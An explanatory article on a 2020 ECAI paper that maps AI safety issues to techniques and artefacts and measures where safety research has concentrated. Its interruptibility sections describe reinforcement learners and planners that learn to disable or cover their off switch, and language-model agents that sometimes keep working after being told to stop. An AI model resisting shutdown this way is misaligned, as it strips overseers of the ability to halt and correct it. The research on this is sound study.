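# AI safety problems across AI paradigms: the ECAI 2020 study by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues

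## What did the paper ask, and what does it mean by an AI paradigm?

AI safety studies how artificial intelligence can cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers usually take one problem and study it in one kind of system. For example, someone who wants to know whether people will always be able to switch off an AI system will often assume that the system learns by trial and error, and work out what could go wrong. Researchers have often just taken for granted that the results hold for other kinds of system.

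José Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Shahar Avin, Jess Whittlestone and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined this habit in *AI Paradigms and AI Safety: Mapping Artefacts and Techniques to Safety Issues*. They presented the paper in August 2020 at the 24th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI 2020), which covers AI research in general. It takes up eight pages of the peer-reviewed proceedings. An "AI paradigm" is, roughly, a way of building or conceiving AI systems, and much of the paper's interest lies in how it makes the term more precise.

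### The questions

The authors start from an example, interruptibility under reinforcement learning. Interruptibility means that an operator can halt a system without the system learning or acting to prevent it. Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Safety researchers link the two because a system that collects reward only while it runs loses reward whenever it is halted. Behaviour that happens to avoid a halt therefore scores better, and training strengthens it even if nobody intends this. But this explanation depends on reward at every step, and it isn't obvious how much of it applies to a system that has none.

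In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the right answer attached, such as X-ray images with a doctor's diagnosis. A reinforcement learner typically gets a score for what it did and has to discover what would have scored better. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. These networks are large webs of simple computing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the errors shrink. Deep learning can use either kind of feedback. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that developers of advanced AI systems generally rely on it.

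Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask what an AI paradigm is and how it changes the understanding and implications of a safety issue, using interruptibility as their example. They also ask whether safety research covers the most representative paradigms and "the right combinations of paradigms with safety issues", and whether researchers following the field's current directions will be able to anticipate more capable systems that do not exist yet.

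These questions call for different methods. Analysis can settle what a paradigm is and how it affects a safety problem. Counting publications can partly settle which paradigms safety research covers, but not whether they are the right ones. If few people write about the safety of some type of system, that may be a dangerous gap, or it may reflect a sensible judgement that the type is harmless or has no future. Anticipation is even harder to assess because the systems in question don't exist yet. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from how early safety researchers took up past paradigms. The authors looked for such evidence in AI Topics, a collection of research and media documents published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and concluded that safety research is not anticipatory enough and leans heavily towards certain paradigms.

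The answer also depends on what counts as safety research, and usage varies a good deal. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), which covers ways to establish that learning machines are fit for use, defines safety as a deployed system operating as its designer intended and completing its task without harming humans. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses what it calls the Engineering Conception, in which AI safety is a largely technical branch of safety engineering. That conception leaves out work that many people in the field would count as central, such as estimating how large the risks from AI are, or philosophical work on what it would mean to align an AI system with human values.

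Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors construe AI safety very broadly, according to Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI alignment. He remarks that they include anything that addresses potential real-world problems with AI systems. A study of unfair hiring software would presumably count, as would a study of machines that resist being switched off. That breadth is defensible in a survey of the whole field, but it means the paper's statements about "safety research" are not specifically about the smaller community that worries about catastrophe.

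### Where the questions came from

The paper's questions come from a project called "Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with something like the human ability to handle a wide variety of tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on the risks of powerful technologies, funded the project. The institute's grant record, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* (2023), lists a recommended amount of $220,000 and names Hernández-Orallo as primary investigator. A page with the same title from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as principal investigator alongside him.

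The project started from the premise that "many paradigms exist, and more will be created", and that AI's benefits and risks take very different forms under each. But its main concern was generality, meaning how wide a range of things a system can do. The CSER page contrasts a machine translation system, which does one job, with a versatile home assistant that takes on more and more daily tasks. The investigators asked whether greater generality brings greater risk. They also asked which trade-offs might be safe, such as between a general system of limited capability and a narrower but more capable one, and whether progress is better thought of as a gradual growth in breadth than as a sudden explosion in performance.

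Little of this appears in the 2020 paper's questions, which are still about paradigms but are no longer organised around generality. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, another paper from the same circle, does take up generality, and treats it, capability and control as separate quantities that bear on risk. Its lead author was John Burden, whom the project appointed to a postdoctoral post from July 2020.

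The study's direct forerunner was *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019), which catalogued features of AI systems that matter for safety. Four of the ECAI paper's five authors, all but Whittlestone, wrote the survey and presented it at SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference. They hoped it would let future research "map AI safety challenges against AI research paradigms" more precisely, a phrase close to the subtitle of the ECAI paper a year later.

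The grant's list of paradigms mixes methods for building a system with descriptions of what a system does. The Future of Life Institute record names reinforcement learning, learning by demonstration, oracles, "cognition as a service", cognitive architectures and brain-inspired AI, among others. Reinforcement learning is a way to train a system, while an oracle, in the AI safety literature, is a system that only answers questions, however it was built. A developer could therefore train an oracle by reinforcement learning. The oracle would then fall under two of the listed paradigms, and a researcher who found a fault in it would not know which of the two the fault came from.

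### Techniques and artefacts

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing two kinds of paradigm, techniques and artefacts. A technique is a method for building AI systems, such as neural networks or planning. An artefact is a kind of AI system characterised by what it does and how it interacts with its surroundings, such as an agent or a swarm. Any working system can be described in both ways, much as "diesel" and "bus" can both describe one vehicle.

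The word "paradigm" can refer to either a technique or an artefact. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, for instance, has a category for work on "alternative paradigms" that might be fundamentally safer than deep learning. One example is Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme that aims to build systems with a mathematical proof that their risk is below a set threshold. In the 2020 paper's terms, this is a search for a new technique, which could still produce the same kinds of artefact, such as assistants.

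One technique can yield many artefacts. The list of accepted papers on ECAI 2020's *Main conference* page (2020) includes work that applies neural networks to conversation systems with a persona, machine translation, a robot that learns in front of a mirror to tell itself from others, and the routing of delivery vehicles. Neural networks tend to make mistakes on inputs unlike those in their training data, so these systems share that weakness, but the consequences differ. The conversation system may tell somebody something false or cruel. The robot may move its arm into a person. A bad delivery route wastes fuel and time, and a dispatcher may well notice it before any van leaves the depot. Someone who studied only the technique would find the shared weakness but miss most of what determines how much harm it does.

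Conversely, people can build one kind of artefact with several techniques. The same conference accepted two papers on question answering, one by Kwabena Amoako Nuamah and Alan Bundy on "explainable inference" in a system called FRANK, and one by Qunbo Wang and colleagues on selecting answers with a Bayesian neural network, which also represents its own uncertainty. Both systems take a question and return an answer, and a user who acts on a wrong answer suffers the same harm in either case. But an engineer who wants to find out why the answer was wrong has to work differently in each. Inference proceeds by steps, so the engineer can in principle go through them and find the bad one. In the neural network, a very large set of numbers together favoured the wrong candidate, so there is no single step to correct.

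A safety problem may come with the technique, with the artefact, or only with a particular pairing of them, and the difference matters in practice. Suppose a researcher shows that a reinforcement learning agent learns to avoid its off switch. If the cause is the reward, the same problem should appear wherever developers use reinforcement learning, including in a system that only talks. If the cause is that the system pursues a goal over a long time and cannot reach it once halted, then an agent built around a planning program should be prone to the same problem, even if it was never trained with a reward. "Reinforcement learning agent" names both a technique and an artefact, so the reader has to guess which of them the result is about. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to be more explicit about which artefacts and techniques an issue may apply to. This seems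 to be the least controversial point in the paper, since it adds only a sentence or two to each publication and doesn't depend on any view about where the field should put its effort.

### The categories

According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the authors defined 14 categories of technique and 10 kinds of artefact to use in their measurements. Shah names seven of these as examples but doesn't define them, so the table gives each word's usual meaning in AI research.

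| Category | Type | Ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Technique | Layers of simple units; training adjusts the strength of the connections between them |
| Planning and scheduling | Technique | A search for a series of actions, or a timetable, that reaches a stated goal |
| Combinatorial optimisation | Technique | A search for the best choice among a finite but usually enormous number of arrangements |
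| Agents | Artefact | Systems that observe their surroundings and act on them in pursuit of a goal |
| Providers | Artefact | Systems that supply a service when a person or another program requests it |
| Dialoguers | Artefact | Systems that hold a conversation |
| Swarms | Artefact | Groups of many units that do a job jointly, usually without central control |

"Provider" is the least settled of these terms, and its entry gives an interpretation rather than an established definition. The grant's list of paradigms includes "cognition as a service", which is probably a similar concept.

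Fourteen techniques and ten artefacts make 140 possible pairs, before counting safety issues. Many of these pairs will be rare or pointless, but the number gives some idea of how little a result about one pair covers. It also suggests why the authors thought it worth asking what research has focused on.

The artefact categories also overlap. A chatbot that can send email and make purchases is both a dialoguer and an agent, and the members of a swarm may be agents themselves. The technique categories have become less useful since 2020. Developers now build nearly all of the most advanced systems with deep learning, so "neural networks" covers almost every system that causes serious concern and does little to distinguish them. Classifying those systems by kind of artefact is more informative.

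## Does a safety problem change with the kind of AI system?

Sorting AI systems by technique and artefact is useful only if safety problems differ from one kind of system to another. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out five research problems about accidents and illustrated them with reinforcement learning agents and supervised learning systems. They acknowledged other paradigms, but thought that "similar issues are likely to arise for other kinds of AI systems". Hernández-Orallo and colleagues quoted these words in their 2019 survey as an assumption behind many accounts of AI safety.

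Amodei and colleagues had already remarked that some of their problems only make sense in reinforcement learning. Safe exploration is probably the clearest example. It concerns a learner that has to try actions to find out what they do. A cleaning robot, for instance, might experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A system that learns from a fixed set of labelled X-rays doesn't try out actions. Distributional shift, in which a system receives inputs unlike its training data, can affect both the robot and the X-ray system.

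Evolutionary computation offers a partial test of the assumption. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and produces new ones by varying those that score best. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, argues that safety issues arise there too, even when the product is as unlike a robot as a credit-scoring formula. That supports Amodei and colleagues, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because evolutionary computation, like reinforcement learning, optimises a score that a designer has chosen. We would expect a badly chosen score to cause problems in both.

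### Features that cut across paradigms

The 2019 survey took a different approach from comparing paradigms wholesale. Its authors listed features that a system may have under any paradigm and that affect how safe it is. They put the features already known to matter into three groups:

- Internal features include whether people can interpret the system's goals and behaviour, how long it runs without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it is disposed to modify itself.
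- The effect of the environment on the system covers feedback, the system's access to its own code, reward mechanism and input or output channels, and the operator's ability to step in. Interruptibility belongs here.
- The effect of the system on the environment depends on whether it can act physically, and on whether people rely on it to prevent harm, as they would with a controller in an energy grid.

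The authors then considered a wider range of features that might matter, drawing on cybernetics, machine learning and safety engineering. They grouped them under eight headings: interaction, computation, integration, anticipation, supervision, modification, motivation and achievement. Much of this part is conjecture, and they don't claim the list is complete.

For interaction, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish systems with neither inputs nor outputs, with only outputs, with only inputs, and with both. Even isolated systems might not be entirely safe. For example, an automated philosopher that only produces text could output convincing arguments for suicide. But nearly all AI systems have both inputs and outputs, and for these the timing of the interaction matters more. Most safety research on reinforcement learning assumes that the system and its environment take turns, regardless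 of how much time passes between turns. This assumption doesn't hold for a robot, because the world can change at any moment, including halfway through a movement.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish five levels of anticipation in AI systems. A model-free system has learned which actions tend to earn reward but can't predict where an action leads, so it may score very well at a video game without being able to foresee that a move will kill the player. A system with a model of the world can foresee that it is about to break something. If it also has a model of its own body, it can foresee what its heavy arm will hit. A model of other agents helps it anticipate what people will do, but also makes it better able to deceive them. At the highest level, a system that models its own mind knows its limitations. The researchers expect this to help with safety, though they also mention the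 possibility of self-awareness and antisocial behaviour. Safety therefore doesn't simply rise or fall across the levels, because a richer model prevents some accidents but makes other kinds of harm possible.

The survey also grades systems by how far they can modify themselves. Some have no memory and handle each input independently. Most learning systems change their data, such as learned weights or rules, but not their learning algorithm. A few can rewrite any part of their own code, but these tend to be unstable. Developers commonly let a system change freely in training, then restrict changes during testing and use. If the system changes after testing, the test results may no longer be very informative. Developers can't always avoid this, because some systems, such as personal assistants, have to keep learning from their users to work well.

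### Interruptibility in a reinforcement learner

In the survey, a system is interruptible if it has a command that switches it off. Adding this command is easy, but making sure that the system doesn't learn to avoid being switched off is harder.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the step of going out, outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers deliberately gave outdoor work the higher reward.

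Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

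- Q-learning's target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over all actions a′ that exist in the new state.
- Sarsa's target is r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose an operator forces the agent to stop in the new state. Q-learning still uses the value of the best action there, so the interruption doesn't change the estimate. Sarsa uses the forced action, whose low value reduces the estimated value of the actions that led the agent to that state. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They fixed Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the one the operator imposed. The proofs require that the agent still gets to try every action in every state, so the operator's command cannot take effect every time early in training.

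They left open whether the same could easily be done for policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly. Langlois and Everitt (2021) partly answer this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They trained agents in a small grid world where a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning or the repaired Sarsa typically left the switch alone. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa disabled it, and so did those trained with an evolution strategy, a form of policy search. The evolution strategy uses only the total reward, so the problem doesn't depend on reward at every step. It is enough that training favours high totals and that interruptions lower them.

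From these results, Langlois and Everitt conclude that whether an algorithm disregards interruptions depends on the precise objective it satisfies in the long run. Researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm learns the value of the behaviour it is following, as Sarsa does, or of some other behaviour, as Q-learning does. The repaired Sarsa contradicts that explanation, because it evaluates the agent's own policy and still disregards interruptions.

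An algorithm that disregards interference with the agent's actions also disregards damage the agent does to itself. In another grid world, a bottle of whisky on the path gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves largely random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa produced agents that drank it, while the agents that disabled their off switch in the first world avoided it. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent is safe because it uses Q-learning.

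### A planner with a fixed goal

The argument about planners here comes from reasoning about how they work, not from an experiment. A planner uses a model of the world to search for actions that reach its goal. Suppose a delivery robot uses the plan most likely to succeed, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will press its off switch on the way. If the model includes the switch and the robot can cover it, a plan that begins by covering the switch may succeed almost every time. Any plan that leaves it uncovered succeeds at most 80% of the time. The search will therefore favour covering the switch on the robot's first day, before anyone has stopped it. A Sarsa agent would have to go through some interruptions before it learned to do the same.

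This planner has no learning update to repair. Its engineers could forbid actions that affect the switch, or read each plan before the robot carries it out. They could also leave the switch out of the model, so that the search would not favour plans that affect it. This is similar to the approach of Orseau and Armstrong, who treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in the environment. They proved that even an idealised agent that plans with a learned model of its environment can be safely interruptible.

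But a robot that doesn't know about its off switch may accidentally park a crate in front of it. It also can't prepare to be stopped. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that someone stops every night at 2am and that should leave its work in good order beforehand. They suspect that preparing for such a stop may need a completely different solution.

### A swarm without a central controller

Making each learner safely interruptible isn't enough when there are several. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car is rewarded for speed and penalized only slightly for following too closely, so it learns to tailgate. Adam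 can still brake in principle, but on a snowy day he may be too afraid of a collision to do it.

Bob's car was never interrupted, but it learned from the interruptions to Adam's car, which its algorithm treats as part of the traffic. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that learners which observe only their own actions can be made safe if they receive a signal whenever an interruption occurs and discard the affected experience. This mechanism is an addition to the system as a whole that Orseau and Armstrong's single robot did not need.

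Two cars are hardly a swarm, though, and many swarms follow simple fixed rules and learn nothing. Again by reasoning alone, such swarms would have no incentive to avoid being halted, but they would be harder to halt. With no central controller, the command has to reach every unit. The 2019 survey mentions the common claim that swarms are more robust than centralised systems but less controllable. The two properties are connected, because a swarm that keeps working when a few units break down will also keep working when an operator has stopped only a few.

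### A language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that uses a model trained largely on text to carry out a task by itself, for instance by editing files and running commands. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) told seven current models to stop in the middle of software tasks. The models mostly complied, but none did so every time, and some cited unfinished work.

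The earlier explanations may not apply to language models. Sarsa's fault shows up when operators interrupt an agent during its training, and a language model may never have been interrupted that way. It also may not explicitly search for the plan most likely to succeed. One plausible guess is that training on finished tasks makes continuing the usual response, and that a request to stop then competes with the original instruction.

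A request to stop also differs from an off switch, because it only works if the model acts on it. An operator can end the program on the server whatever the model does. An agent can therefore be fully interruptible in the survey's sense and still carry on after someone has told it to stop.

### Problems that come with a body

Some safety concerns depend much more on the artefact than on the technique. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey embodied AI, meaning systems that sense and act through a physical body, such as service robots, drones and self-driving cars. They point out that a perception model that is harmless by itself can become hazardous once it controls motors.

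Physical actions are also typically irreversible, so Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover from a failure as a separate requirement from the ability to withstand faults. They add that the safeguards developed for chatbots cover few of the risks of physical action. A filter for harmful text doesn't check whether a movement is within the machine's limits or whether there is room for it, and a polite instruction can still lead to a dangerous movement.

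Their survey divides an embodied system into four layers: the physical parts, the system software that connects them, the algorithms that perceive and decide, and the remote services and data. The choice of AI technique mostly affects the algorithms, but problems can start in any layer and spread to others. An attacker who feeds false signals to a laser sensor can hide an obstacle from the robot, and sound planning software may then steer into it. Replacing a neural network with a hand-written planner wouldn't help, because the sensor data would still lack the obstacle. Similarly, ISO/TS 15066, a standard for robots that work beside people, sets limits on force, pressure and energy according to what the human body can bear, so the limits are the same however the robot computes its movements.

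Interruptibility also changes when an AI system has a body, because stopping can be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly ceasing to act may be far from passive if a robot is carrying a heavy box. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air can fall on people below. Whatever AI technique it uses, a robot therefore needs a safe way to stop as well as an off switch. Orseau and Armstrong's framework allows for this, since an interruption can make the agent step away from a cliff instead of freezing.

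### What carries over

An operator must be able to stop every system discussed here, but not all of them have an incentive to resist. That incentive should appear when a system optimises some outcome, interruptions count against that outcome, and the system can influence whether they happen. Ordinary Sarsa, the evolution strategy and a planner whose model includes the switch meet all three conditions, but Q-learning and a swarm with fixed rules do not. For language-model agents, the cause of any resistance is still uncertain.

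Remedies transfer least well from one kind of AI system to another. For example, changing Sarsa's update rule doesn't help a planner, and it doesn't stop Bob's car from tailgating. The harm from a halt that fails or comes at a bad moment depends mainly on the artefact and where people use it.

So for this problem at least, Amodei and colleagues were largely right about where to look, and they never claimed that the solutions would transfer. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues seem right to ask researchers to name the technique and the artefact, but broad names may not be enough. "Reinforcement learning" covers both Q-learning and Sarsa, and those two gave opposite results in the off-switch test.

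## How did the authors measure where safety research goes, and what did they find?

To judge whether a technique gets disproportionate attention in safety research, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues needed documents on AI as a whole as well as on safety. If half of safety papers were about neural networks, for example, that would be remarkable only if neural networks took up much less than half of AI research. AI Topics could supply both kinds of document. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the team analysed trends in the attention that each technique and each kind of artefact received, in AI safety and in AI generally.

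### What AI Topics holds

AI Topics contains both research and media documents. Researchers can write about a danger before anyone has built the system, but newspapers usually wait for a product or an accident. Someone who counted both kinds of document would therefore probably date the attention to safety later than someone who counted only research.

A program called NewsFinder gathered the news. In 2012, according to the AI Magazine article *NewsFinder*, it searched 37 preferred online sources, then queried Google News for stories that these had missed. It searched the BBC for "artificial intelligence" and "robots", and several of its other sources were robotics feeds. News gathered this way will contain a lot about robots and little about, say, timetabling software, which journalists seldom call AI. Comparing safety documents with all documents from the same collection removes some of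 this bias, but not all of it if robot stories are more likely than others to be about accidents.

Any collection of research documents has a similar problem. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI research into 150 topics and finds that journal articles emphasise topics like fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conference papers are more likely to be about robotics or deep learning. A collection that favours conferences will therefore make deep learning look more dominant than one that favours journals.

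### Over- and under-representation

One way to compare safety research with AI research is to divide a technique's share of safety documents by its share of all AI documents. A quotient above 1 means that safety researchers give the technique more attention than AI researchers in general do, and a quotient below 1 means that they give it less. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Technique | All AI documents | Safety documents | Share of all AI | Share of safety | Quotient |
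|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 3,000 | 250 | 30% | 50% | 1.67 |
| Planning | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 2% | 0.20 |
| Everything else | 6,000 | 240 | 60% | 48% | 0.80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Planning is under-represented among safety documents by a factor of five. Equivalently, 1% of planning documents concern safety, compared with 5% of AI documents overall. Small counts make these quotients unstable. Five more papers on safe planning from a single workshop would raise the quotient from 0.20 to about 0.30.

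*A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) uses a quotient that is interpreted the same way, so a value above 1 means a topic is over-represented in a category of the preprint repository arXiv. The paper also found that topics tied to symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and symbols, had declined in relative importance.

That decline matters because a quotient of 1 doesn't guarantee variety. If neural networks grew to 70% of all AI documents and safety researchers matched that share, every quotient could be 1, but all other techniques together would get only 30% of the safety research. AI research may have become more concentrated in this way. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* measures inequality between topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics have equal shares and approaches 1 when a single topic has nearly everything. The coefficient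 fell until around 2012 and then began to rise, possibly because of deep learning. Safety research could therefore have become more concentrated since 2012 just by following the same trend as the rest of AI.

### The findings

In their abstract, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that safety research is lopsided and not anticipatory enough, but they give no figures. Shah's summary is the source of the paper's best-known number, a delay of about five years between the emergence of an AI paradigm and safety research into it. Shah calls this delay the main conclusion and adds that safety research tends to neglect paradigms that are not dominant.

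These two findings are related but separate. If safety researchers mostly take up a paradigm once it has become important, at any given time they will have written little about the minor ones, including any that will be important later. But they could also react to the dominant paradigm within months and still ignore all the others.

To measure a delay, we need to know when each paradigm emerged in AI generally and when safety researchers took it up. A simple method is to date both by when the paradigm reaches a set share of documents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technique reaches 5% of all AI documents in 2008 and 5% of safety documents in 2013, a delay of five years. With a threshold of 1%, the dates might be 2006 and 2008, a delay of only two years, because a few safety researchers started early and most came later. Both answers are correct, so a figure like Shah's is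 best taken as a rough indication that safety research came second, by years rather than months.

Raw counts can even make safety research seem to lag when it doesn't. For example, a field might publish 5,000 AI documents a year, 100 of them about safety. A new technique makes up 1% of both sets in its first year, and its share of each doubles every year. If "emergence" means ten documents in a year, the technique emerges in AI in the first year, with 50 documents. In safety it has 1, 2, 4 and 8 documents in the first four years and passes ten only in the fifth. Safety research appears to lag by four years, although safety researchers were as interested in the technique as everyone else. Comparing shares instead of counts avoids this error.

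The field's recent growth could similarly make safety research seem slow to address new techniques. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted publications and found a significant increase in research activity since 2015. If hardly anyone wrote about AI safety before then, safety research on every technique that emerged around 2010 would seem to have started about five years later. The ECAI paper's broad definition of safety reduces this problem because it includes older work. For example, Juric and colleagues found that AI ethics research had been growing steadily since 2003.

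Some of a real delay could also be unavoidable, because papers take time to write and publish, and some faults are hard to study before a system has them. The five-year gap therefore supports the claim that safety research has followed AI paradigms, but it doesn't show how much of the delay could have been avoided.

### How far a count of documents can be trusted

The drawback of the broad definition is that it changes which documents are in the sample. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) mapped the two fields separately, using 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. A definition that covered both would roughly double the safety sample. It would also change the mix of topics, since the most frequent concern in the ethics papers is bias in automated decision-making. A technique could look well covered by safety research because many people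 study whether it is fair, even if nobody has studied whether it can be switched off.

Every method of assigning documents to categories also has its own errors. The search terms that Juric and colleagues published show how this happens with keywords. Their query for interruptibility required the term "AI", the word "risk", and either "interruptibility" or "corrigibility" (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it). It would miss a paper on "shutdown" that used neither of the last two words. Another query was simply "adversarial examples", meaning inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a system fail. Researchers mostly use this phrase about neural networks, so part of any concentration on neural networks that the search finds will come from the choice of phrase.

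Many safety documents also aren't about any particular technique. A proposal for licensing AI developers or a philosophical paper on human values may apply to neural networks and automated planners alike. Leaving such documents out of a count underestimates the attention to minor paradigms, while classifying them by whatever technique they use as an example probably overestimates the attention to the dominant one.

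Finally, a count treats all documents as equal. A hundred papers that each improve slightly on the same test count a hundred times as much as one proof that settles a question. A count also doesn't show which results carry over to other paradigms. Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents would presumably count as reinforcement learning, but it includes a proof about an idealised agent that plans. Lehman's single paper on evolutionary computation applies a list of known safety problems to a technique that safety researchers had mostly ignored. Both cases suggest that safety research may cover minor paradigms somewhat better than their document counts imply. However, remedies for interruptibility transferred poorly between kinds of system, so one can't assume that research on the dominant paradigm covers the rest.

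### Other counts of safety research

Several other studies have counted safety papers, but none makes the same comparison as the ECAI study. Juric and colleagues, who published shortly before it, searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019. They refined their queries until about 90% of the papers in samples of the results were relevant. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research. They found 2,666 papers in two databases on 1 November 2023 and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. After reading titles and abstracts, then full texts, they kept 383. Their 2026 map adds 1,397 papers to the 383, largely from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations, with a cut-off in July 2025. Its ethics papers are the complete proceedings since 2018 of the two main AI ethics conferences.

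| Study | What it sorts documents by | What it compares safety with |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Technique and artefact | AI in general |
| Juric and colleagues | Subfield of safety, with a separate count of keywords | Nothing outside safety |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025 review | Type of risk and type of method | Nothing outside safety |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 map | Type of risk and way to reduce it | AI ethics |

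The keyword count by Juric and colleagues is the closest of these to a count by paradigm. Among the techniques, deep learning appeared as a keyword 1,910 times, decision trees 1,017 times, fuzzy systems 929 times and genetic algorithms, a form of evolutionary computation, 738 times. Knowledge-based systems, which reason from facts and rules written by people, appeared 636 times. Deep learning thus appeared only about three times as often as knowledge-based systems, a much older approach, which is a smaller gap than one might expect from the ECAI paper's conclusion.

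The two results are compatible, however. The keyword count pools 35 years, so older work on fuzzy and knowledge-based systems may hide a strong recent shift to deep learning. The queries were also so broad that *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most technical safety papers of any journal, with 249. Without a count of all AI papers, it is also impossible to tell whether 636 is a lot or a little for knowledge-based systems.

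In their 2025 review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by topic. The largest group concerns noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data, and the smallest concerns undesirable behaviour, which includes agents that resist correction. Paradigms appear only in a separate analysis, in which they plotted the terms that tend to occur together in titles and abstracts. The terms formed four clusters, one each on people and society, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks, especially on deep neural networks.

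Three of the four clusters belong to machine learning, which seems to match the concentration that the ECAI paper describes, but the choice of search terms may have produced some of this pattern. The terms were "artificial intelligence" and similar phrases, along with machine learning and four of its varieties, including supervised and reinforcement learning. They did not include planning, evolutionary computation or swarms, so a paper on safe planning would have turned up only if it also used one of the listed terms.

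The review does point to one gap in artefacts, with relatively little research testing embodied AI systems in the real world. Its selection rules may have made this gap look larger, because they excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application area, as work on a particular kind of machine often is.

In the 2026 map, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper up to three categories based on its title and abstract. One of them labelled all the papers, in random order. The most common risk among the safety papers had changed from noise and outliers to system misspecification, such as poor modelling choices and overfitting. The field may have changed, but the difference could also come from the sample, which had grown more than fourfold, mostly with papers from selected organisations.

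Several of the methods that distinguish the safety papers from the ethics papers exist only for neural networks or were developed for them. They include circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a network jointly produce its output, and monitoring the reasoning that a language model writes down. This is indirect evidence that safety research concentrates on one technique. It can't show over-representation in the ECAI paper's sense, because it compares safety research with ethics research, not with AI research as a whole.

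A narrower count gives a similar impression. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found only two papers in its category for alternatives to deep learning. The low number is unsurprising because it covers companies that build their products with deep learning. Independent researchers may well have written more.

None of these studies measured a delay, but two of their dates allow a rough estimate. Inequality between AI topics began to rise around 2012, and the 2025 review found that the number of safety papers grew from 2016 on, which its authors attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. The gap is about four years, close to Shah's figure. But this is only one case, and the second date marks growth in safety research generally, not in research on the safety of deep learning.

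In the 2026 map, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe safety research as primarily "anticipatory", meaning that it aims to reduce risks from what AI systems may become capable of, while ethics research has long dealt with tangible harms. This is compatible with the ECAI paper, in which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues are concerned with whether safety research is ready for kinds of system that don't yet matter much. For example, a paper on how a future language model might deceive its developers is anticipatory in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sense, but it does nothing to prepare for a technique that might replace language models.

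## Should safety research be spread across more paradigms?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want researchers to name techniques and artefacts so that the field can find gaps and cover a broader range of issues. This is a much weaker request than asking researchers to move from the dominant paradigm to neglected ones, which would mean less work on the systems people use now.

Meeting the modest request would also save time later. If a new technique takes over, somebody will have to decide which old results still hold, and that will be much quicker if the authors have said what each result depends on.

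### The argument for moving effort

The argument for the stronger request has four premises:

1. Safety problems, or at least their remedies, differ from one paradigm to another.
2. The most dangerous future systems may rest on a paradigm that is minor today or doesn't exist yet.
3. Safety research on a new paradigm takes years.
4. Safety researchers mostly study whatever is dominant at the time.

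If all four premises are true, systems built on a new paradigm could become dangerous before anyone knows how to make them safe. The interruptibility cases support the first, at least for remedies. The delay and the concentration that the ECAI paper reports support the last two.

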